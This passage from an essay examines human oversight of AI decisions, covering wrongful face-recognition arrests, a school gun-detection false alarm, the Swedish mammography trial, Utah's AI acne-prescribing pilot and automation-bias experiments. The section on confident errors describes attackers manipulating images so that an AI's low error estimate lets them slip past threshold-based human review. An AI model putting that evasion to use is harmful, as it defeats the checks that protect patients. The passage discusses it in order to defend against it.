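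Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the man presented the cheque. Osorio then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case.

Judge S. Chad Meredith let the wrongful-arrest suit proceed on 6 November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that Osorio could not show such a violation. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that a detective cannot leave it to software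 to decide whether there are grounds for arrest.

The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who is right, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this stage a judge asks whether the claims would amount to a violation if they were true. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, and courts elsewhere need not follow it.

Judge Meredith saw good reason to think that no one would have issued the arrest warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The detective and whoever approved the warrant had both nominally checked the software's answer. If the complaint is accurate, the detective did not examine the match properly and the second person did not know how much depended on it. A second signature adds no protection in these conditions, and the EU's two-person rule for face matches could fail in the same way if the second verifier relied on the first.

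An Ohio case raises the same problem. Cleveland police investigating a killing in February 2024 sent shop footage to a state intelligence group, which searched for the face with software from Clearview AI. The police did not disclose that they had relied on face recognition when they applied for a search warrant, according to *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio. The ACLU, a civil-rights group, supports the defendant in the appeal.

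### Jacksonville and Fargo

In Florida, software matched Robert Dillon to a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lived five hours away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Police had searched a database of licence-plate readings and found no sign of his car near the restaurant, according to the ACLU of Florida, which helps represent him. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported that he told officers he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used the match against his alibi.

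Dillon's lawyers accuse the police of concealing the evidence in his favour when they applied for the arrest warrant. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), they argue that officers used the software as a substitute for an investigation. They are suing the city of Jacksonville Beach and the sheriff of Jacksonville as well as individual officers, and want a court to order policy changes. This approach partly addresses Elish's worry that the person closest to the software will take all the blame.

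Jacksonville officers also arrested an innocent 38-year-old father, whom the press calls "Nick". The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The police still had a report on the case after a judge ordered them to expunge it. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the city's wrongful arrests to officers who treated the software's candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest when they should have investigated independently.

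Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military ID to withdraw money from banks, and face-recognition software pointed to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to the local broadcaster WDAY, a detective compared her pictures with the surveillance images and wrote that her features, build and hair matched. Lipps spent more than five months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2025, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

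The Fargo detective did look at the images, and agreed with the software. This problem is predictable because face-matching software searches large collections of photographs for people who look alike, so an innocent person at the top of its list will often resemble the suspect. Comparing the same two faces again is therefore a weak check. Before the arrest, the police could have asked for the bank records, which were strong evidence.

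### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

Harm sometimes happens even when reviewers catch the mistake. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. The school district's security staff reportedly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after finding no weapon. The principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and found no weapon.

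If the school's account is right, the reviewers caught the error, but their decision did not stop the response. The alert had reached the principal as well as the security staff, and a cancellation works only if everyone who might act on the alert receives it. The superintendent said the programme had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert and have people check it. The software and the reviewers did do that, but the arrangement as a whole did not protect the student.

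The district could have required security staff to confirm each alert before anyone else received it. With a real gun, that would delay the response when seconds matter. Schools therefore have some reason to send alerts to several people at once, and a district that does so needs a way to call off the response as quickly as it began.

### Checking every alert in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia ran live face recognition at 43 locations from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with a person reviewing each alert. The cameras scanned about 1.38 million faces, and police made 122 arrests. Nine alerts were wrong. Officers spoke to all nine people wrongly flagged and arrested none of them, and nobody complained, according to Police Commissioner Col Blanch. These figures come from the police and are reported in *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells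 face-recognition software.

The police calculated an error rate of 0.00065% by dividing the nine wrong alerts by all the faces scanned. Almost nobody who walked past a camera was on the watchlist, so this rate is a poor guide to how far to trust an alert. If each of the 122 arrests followed one correct alert, and no other alerts were correct, about 7% of the alerts were wrong. Research at the University of Essex on earlier police deployments in London found that 14 of the 22 matches (64%) that led officers to stop someone were wrong. Better software may explain much of the difference, so the comparison does not show that Western Australia had better reviewers.

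The trial is encouraging, but the reviewers' contribution is unclear. Officers approached all nine people, so the reviewers had not stopped any of those nine false alerts. They may have dismissed other false alerts that the police did not count, or they may have let every one through. Unlike the software, the officers in the street could question people and ask for identification, and those conversations probably prevented the arrests.

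Even when the check worked, police stopped nine people who had done nothing. Most would presumably prefer that to a night in jail, but the number of stops would grow with the number of cameras. At the trial's rate of one false alert for roughly 153,000 faces, a network that scanned a million faces a day would send officers to six or seven innocent people every day.

### Whether review failed or never happened

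Supporters of human oversight can fairly say that the arrests in Kentucky and Florida do not show what a proper review would achieve. If the complaints are accurate, the officers ignored or never looked for evidence that would have cleared the suspects, although checking it required no unusual skill with faces. Osorio could prove that he was not at the bank, and Dillon's alibi was available before his arrest.

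Green would reply that a policy has to work with the people who will carry it out. A rule that detectives must investigate does little if they regularly treat a match as conclusive, and the Florence department's policy did not protect Osorio. This is a good argument against relying on the written rule alone, but it does not show that officers would ignore a rule that courts enforced, for instance by refusing warrants based only on a match. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

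Nobody knows how often the check fails, which makes the dispute hard to settle. Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. Police forces do not generally publish how many matches their detectives investigated and rejected, so those 15 cases could come from a process that nearly always works or one that often fails. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because some suspects never learn that software identified them.

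The evidence that cleared Osorio, Dillon and Lipps came from outside the image, and so did whatever the nine people in Perth and elsewhere told the officers who stopped them. The critics therefore have a stronger case against sign-off that consists of looking at the AI's answer than against all human oversight of these systems.

### What the critics propose

Green wants governments to adopt what he calls institutional oversight, rather than remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. If the plan relied on reviewers, the agency would need experimental evidence that people can oversee this algorithm and that it improves their decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had approved it. Green would ban some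 uses outright, including police face recognition, which he thinks violates civil liberties even when it is accurate.

Testing reviewers in advance would directly address the false assurance in the arithmetic above, because the agency would have to measure the catch rate it was counting on. It would help less with officers who do well in a test but skip the check at work. Green therefore wants agencies that adopt an algorithm to keep monitoring how people use it.

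Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and the machine as one system. For police face recognition, they suggest minimum accuracy standards, tests of how well the software lets people intervene, training and job security for reviewers, and regular audits. They also criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for placing no direct duty on user organisations to train or support the people overseeing a system. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly addresses this criticism.

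In *Humans Outside the Loop*, law professor Charlotte Tschider describes how contracts and the current rules on negligence and defective products distance AI companies from the harm their products cause. Tschider proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it, who design and build the system. This would give developers a stronger reason to prevent errors that no reviewer could catch. It could also weaken the reviewer's reason to look carefully, so a court would still need to hold a careless reviewer, such as a detective, responsible for their own part.

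Other researchers think human review is worth repairing. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who agree that involving a clinician does not by itself make oversight meaningful. Their conditions for effective review resemble those of Gaube and colleagues and include a practical ability to intervene, which the Baltimore County reviewers apparently lacked. If Osorio's account is right, Kilmer had the time and authority to investigate but did not use them. No list of conditions can prevent that unless someone also checks that the review took place.

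## The case for human review of selected decisions only

Supporters of selective review accept much of the critics' case. They argue that a person who has to approve every decision will approve most without looking hard, so they want fewer reviews and more time for each. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of mammograms a week, and most show no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues report that programmes are already short of radiologists, and expect the work to grow as guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies. Under selective review, fewer people, or none, look at the remaining cases, so the approach depends heavily on choosing the right cases to review.

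### Separate roles for AI and radiologist

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue for dividing the work of radiology between radiologists and AI. Hospitals usually use AI to assist radiologists. Both read the same image, and the radiologist decides how much weight to give the AI's reading. Rajpurkar and Topol think this often goes badly, because some radiologists ignore good advice and others follow bad advice.

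In one arrangement, the AI first does tasks such as gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In another, the radiologist interprets the images and the AI helps with the report. In the most far-reaching arrangement, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest. Clearly normal chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for the AI to handle alone.

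A radiologist who never sees the AI's opinion can't be misled by it. But a case read only by the AI loses the benefit of a second reader who makes mistakes on different images. Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists therefore makes sense only if someone can tell in advance which cases the AI is likely to get right and how much a mistake would matter.

### When a case is worth reviewing

One way to choose is to compare the harm that a review prevents on average with the harm and cost that it adds. Let *p* be the estimated chance that the AI is wrong about a particular case, *H* the harm of an error that nobody corrects, *H*′ the harm of a wrong override and *k* the cost of the review. As before, *c* is the catch rate and *o* the wrong-override rate. A person should review the case when:

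*pcH* > (1 − *p*)*oH*′ + *k*

The left side is the average harm prevented. The right side is the average harm added when the AI was right and the reviewer changes its answer, plus the cost of the review. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and review costs nothing, this is the same break-even condition as in the earlier arithmetic of review, applied to a single case. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which review is worthwhile:

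*p* > (*oH*′ + *k*)/(*cH* + *oH*′)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. An uncorrected error does harm worth 10,000, a wrong override does harm worth 1,000 and a review costs 20, all in dollars or another common unit. Review is then worthwhile when the AI's chance of being wrong is above a threshold of 40/6,020, or about 0.7%. If the chance is 2%, a review prevents harm worth 120 on average and costs about 40, including the expected harm from wrong overrides. If the chance is 0.1%, it still costs about 40 but prevents harm worth only 6.

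The threshold moves a long way when a single figure changes:

| Change to the example | Review when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| The catch rate falls to 10% | 3.9% |
| The wrong-override rate rises to 5% | 1.2% |
| A review costs 100 | 2.0% |
| An uncorrected error does harm worth 100,000 | 0.07% |

A hospital with weak reviewers should therefore review fewer cases. Improving the reviewers would be better, but until the hospital does that, the drawbacks of many of their reviews outweigh the benefits.

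The figures from the original example, applied to 10,000 images, illustrate what selecting cases for human review can achieve. The AI has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on each of 9,000 images and a 5% chance on each of the other 1,000, so it makes 59 errors on average.

| Policy | AI errors left | Wrong overrides | Cost of reviews | Total harm and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 59 | 0 | 0 | 590,000 |
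| Review everything | 24 | 199 | 200,000 | 635,000 |
| Review the 1,000 doubtful images | 29 | 19 | 20,000 | 329,000 |

Reviewing every image leaves the fewest AI errors, but it is the most expensive policy overall because reviewers spend more time and wrongly override some correct AI decisions. Reviewing only the doubtful images catches nearly as many errors in a tenth of the time. A hospital that cannot review every case above the threshold should start with those where the expected gain from review is largest.

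The calculation depends on an accurate *p*. If the software's estimated chance of error is 2% for a group of images, it should be wrong on about 2% of them. Reviewers may also perform worse under selective review. Their catch rate may be lower on difficult images than on a normal mix, and they may lose skill if they see fewer cases.

Setting *H* and *H*′ still requires a value judgement. The rule is also based only on outcomes, so a low *p* is no reply to the argument from dignity.

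### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, which screens retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them, is an early precedent for leaving people out of some decisions. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people with diabetes who are screened have more than mild eye disease. At the accuracy the FDA reported, the software would correctly refer 87 of them and needlessly refer about 95 of the other 900. Specialists would see about 182 people instead of 1,000, and about half of those they saw would have more than mild disease. The software would clear the other 818, including 13 (about 1.6%) who had more than mild disease.

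The chance of error is therefore about 52% for a referral and 1.5% for an all-clear, so specialists spend their time on referrals, where the software is most often wrong. Whether 1.5% is low enough to skip human review depends on how much harm a missed case does. The disease often progresses slowly, and the advice to return in 12 months gives the clinic another chance to find it. But a patient whose disease is already severe could lose some of their sight during that year.

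The comparison with a specialist's examination also assumes that the patient would get one. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered one group an AI eye examination on the spot and referred the other to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. Requiring a specialist to read every image might have made each result more reliable, but it would have done little for patients who were never examined.

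### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on selective review by radiologists comes from MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored examinations for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10 or that the software failed to score, and one radiologist read the rest. Only 7.2% of the group's examinations scored 10, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

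The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to turn on the software's marks only after reading the images themselves. The researchers showed the score deliberately, hoping it would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk examinations and less inclined to recall women with low scores. In effect, they were trying to use a kind of automation bias to improve screening.

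*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) uses two years of follow-up to compare the groups' interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026), which reproduces The Lancet's press release, gives the counts behind the rates.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
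|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a strong result for selective review, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

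The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to test whether the AI arrangement was at most 20% worse than the usual one, and it narrowly passed. The press release says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

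Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest kind of early, non-invasive cancer, which is reassuring, but longer follow-up is needed to show how many of the women benefited.

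At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, and for most women the AI replaced the second reader. The trial therefore did not test removing people altogether, and Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial also changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of choosing cases for double reading from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks.

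The remaining radiologist probably mattered a great deal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in a separate set of mammograms, the version of Transpara used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 44 of the 338 cancers had lower scores, and finding them depended on one radiologist.

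Radiologists also kept false alarms down. The software labelled 655 women's examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%. Automatic recall would have recalled about 400 more women, though some of those may have had cancer.

The results come from one country, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that divided the work differently. The AI read mammograms in addition to two radiologists, who could not see its results. Examinations with high AI scores went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged them. This keeps the three opinions independent but saves the radiologists no time on the initial reading.

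### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is letting software prescribe acne treatments from photographs. Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot there on 5 October 2026 for adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients upload pictures of their face in different lighting, along with basic health information, and the software analyses them and recommends a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

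The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), leaves the methods of oversight to an attached proposal and safety protocol. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
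- In a second stage covering 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- From then on, physicians review a sample of prescriptions once a week.

The pilot has a human in the loop only for the first 100 patients. Press accounts differ on whether the second stage covers 500 further patients or ends with the 500th. A daily review can still stop a patient from using the wrong cream for long, but when physicians check only weekly samples, some prescriptions will get no review.

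Reviewing 100 patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors among *n* patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.5% after 600. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, though, and automation bias may have raised the figure if clinicians saw the recommendation before forming their own view.

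If the other 4% were all errors, *p* would be far above the 0.7% threshold in the invented example. But a wrong acne cream usually does much less harm than a missed cancer. With harms of 200 for an uncorrected error and 100 for a wrong override, and the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises to 18%, and routine review is no longer worth its cost. That calculation uses average harm, which can be low even when a few cases are serious. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, for example, and a photograph of a face does not show whether the patient is pregnant.

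The agreement deals with accountability without requiring a signature on each prescription. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the software's outputs cause. The company also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Gerke asks whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

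### When the AI is wrong but confident

The main objection to selective review is that the AI usually estimates its own probability of error, *p*. A manipulated image can make the AI confident in a wrong answer, so the estimate of *p* is low and no person reviews the case.

Suppose the software estimates a 0.1% chance of error, but the true chance is 50% because someone has manipulated the image. Using the figures from the original example, a review would be worth 2,970 on average after costs. The hospital would skip it because, at 0.1%, a review appears to lose 34. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep trying images until the estimated chance of error for one falls below it.

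Confident errors also occur without an attack. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Transpara gave its top score to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish arrangement, most of the women with these cancers would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but did not raise the share of interval cancers. A second radiologist would not have found all the interval cancers. The press release on the Swedish trial cites estimates that only 20% to 30% of them could have been spotted on the previous mammogram.

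The strength of this objection depends on how common manipulation is. With the same invented figures, reviewing every confident case is worthwhile if at least about one in 88 is manipulated in this way. If the images also deceive reviewers, so that they catch only 10% of the resulting errors, the threshold rises to about one in 15. A hospital that takes its own scans has little reason to expect rates like these. A service that accepts photographs from strangers who want a particular drug or payment might have to take such rates seriously, and could reasonably review more of its cases for that reason alone.

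### Random samples and limits on harm

Supporters of selective review reply that the choice of cases need not rest on the AI's confidence alone. One remedy is to send a random share of the confident cases to a person, since an attacker cannot predict which ones. If reviewers see a share *s* of the cases and catch a share *c* of the errors among them, the chance that they notice at least one of *m* wrong outputs is:

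1 − (1 − *sc*)^*m*

If reviewers check a random 10% of outputs and catch 60% of the errors they see, they have a 6% chance of noticing a single wrong output and about a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 50. If they catch only 10% of the errors they see, those chances fall to 1% and about 40%. Random sampling can therefore expose a repeated attack or a persistent fault, but it does little to protect an individual patient. It also gives the hospital an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong when it is confident, provided the reviewers can recognise the errors.

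Utah uses random samples in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges.

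Another remedy is to have a person check every decision that could cause more than a certain level of harm, however low *p* is. The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification works this way, since it covers even matches with a very high score.

Reviewing only high-stakes decisions fails if the AI's own reading determines which decisions are high-stakes. A hospital might have a radiologist check every scan in which the AI flags a possible tumour, but if someone manipulated a scan to hide a tumour, the AI would report a healthy lung and nobody would check it. Utah's exclusion of severe acne may have the same weakness. If the software judges severity from the photographs, a misleading photograph could prevent a clinician from seeing a severe case.

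The restriction to skin treatments is more robust, because the software cannot prescribe anything stronger, whatever the photograph shows. The restriction limits the harm from an error without anyone needing to predict which cases will go wrong. Nolla's patients also have weekly check-ins, and those who are not improving go to a clinician even if the software's confidence in the original prescription was high. Cancer screening has no equivalent, since a woman whose tumour the software has missed may feel well for months.

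## Whether reviewers catch the AI's ordinary mistakes

Supporters and critics of human review disagree most directly about how many of the AI's mistakes reviewers catch. In experiments on genuine images, reviewers have caught between about 20% and 75% of the mistakes, depending on the task and the reviewer's experience.

### How a suggestion changes the review

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the reviewer replaces a correct judgement with the system's wrong one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems, for example in aviation, made both kinds.

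A mark on an image draws the reviewer's eye to one place, so they may pay less attention to the rest. If there is no mark, they may stop searching sooner. Conti (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who sees that the software has found nothing, quickly signs the report as negative and misses a small tumour. The software's suggestions can also change how reviewers judge what they see. A faint shadow may seem more worrying with a mark around it and less worrying without one. Telling reviewers to search for longer might help those who overlook a tumour, but not those who see it and dismiss it.

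Researchers use eye tracking to tell these explanations apart. Jessie Gommers of the Swedish trial also worked on an earlier experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the suspicious spots instead of 4.4, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that they also detected cancer more accurately. Searching less of the breast is efficient when the software points to the right place, but it could lead radiologists to overlook a cancer that the software misses.

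### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software is wrong. Ten readers from the UK's national breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements in both rounds. They had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women for whom it raised a false alarm. The software was right about the other 32 cases, 26 of which were cancers.

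The software missed 14 cancers. The readers' median sensitivity for these was 71% without AI, or about ten cancers, and 39% with it, or five or six. A hospital that tested its radiologists without the software would therefore expect them to miss 29 of every 100 such cancers, but they would miss 61 when using it.

The software may still do more good than harm overall, because it may also help readers find the cancers it flags. If the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers and lowers readers' detection of those by 32 percentage points, it must raise detection of the flagged cancers by more than 32*m*/(1 − *m*) points for readers to find more cancers overall. That threshold is 3.6 points if the AI misses 10% of cancers and 8 points if it misses 20%. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI, so the gains can outweigh the losses in practice.

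On those 14 cases, the readers correctly cleared more of the healthy women with AI than without it, even though the software had falsely marked something on every image. Specificity was 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI. Only two did so after the software put three marks on it, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

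The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. On the missed cancers, fixations, or pauses of the gaze, fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers take this as a sign of reduced search effort, and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change the readers' fixations. But over a 25-second reading, the drop on missed cancers is less than one fixation, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Reduced search effort is probably only part of the explanation. The readers raised fewer alarms with AI on both sets of cases, which suggests they had also become less willing to recall anyone.

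Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't rule out that the readers became stricter in the second round regardless of the AI. Each of the 14 missed cancers counts for about seven percentage points of a reader's sensitivity, so a few unusual images could have influenced the result.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

An earlier experiment produced even lower catch rates. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

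The last column of this table applies the earlier formula for errors after review to the published averages. The suggestions alone were wrong 30% of the time.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

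The two less experienced groups ended up with more errors than there were in the suggestions they were checking. They followed most of the wrong suggestions and changed about a fifth of the right ones. The most experienced radiologists caught nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but overrode so many correct ones that their review barely reduced the total number of errors. BI-RADS is a demanding test, though, because a radiologist can choose the wrong category without changing the patient's care.

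The experiment had no round without suggestions, so it does not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the figures do not apply directly to practice because the system was simulated.

Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Taib's experienced readers also resisted false alarms, but experience did not help them when the software missed a cancer. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations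 in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Computer assistance may even do more harm to skilled readers than to less skilled ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis of an older generation of mammography software. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best.

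### Mistakes that the reviewer would have made anyway

A reviewer can also miss the AI's mistake without being influenced by it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI, in two rounds four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, they changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

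The catch rate was therefore at most 27 out of 120, or 23%, about as low as among the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. Without the AI's influence, it would have been at most 33%. The pathologists and the model mostly found the same cases difficult, and this overlap weakens the argument that people and models fail on different images. Training pathologists to resist automation bias could have prevented at most the 12 changes, not the other 81 errors.

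*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Participants did better with AI overall. They often resisted suggestions that contradicted their first impression, whether or not the suggestion was right. Automation bias therefore occurs in pathology, but it is not always the main reason reviewers fail to correct the AI.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

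The largest of these radiology experiments found that radiologists give the AI too little weight on average. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, and with the addition of the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. The radiologists estimated the probability that each possible finding was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five specialists.

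The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4%. This supports the argument that people add value by knowing things that the image doesn't show.

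The average combines opposite effects. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had confidently, and often correctly, ruled a finding out.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

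The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined two independent opinions perfectly would give both a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. If the two opinions are independent, the correct answer is 50%, but the estimated formula predicts that the radiologist would answer about 30%.

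The radiologists also tended to treat the AI's opinion as independent when it wasn't. In the pneumonia example, the AI may be reacting to the same shadow that led the radiologist to say 20%. If its prediction therefore adds nothing, the correct answer is still 20%, and 30% is too high. A radiologist can thus give the AI too little weight in general and still be misled by it in a particular case. This helps reconcile the experiment with the low catch rates in mammography.

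Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Rajpurkar, one of those colleagues, also made a similar proposal with Topol. The experiment supports the proposal for the radiologists and AI it tested, but 48% of the radiologists improved with AI, so a hospital would want to know whether its own radiologists do.

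### Matching faces

In face matching, suggestions have had a smaller effect. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Some saw no suggestion. Others saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that the labels came from a computer or from another human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so half the labels were wrong.

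| Label shown | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

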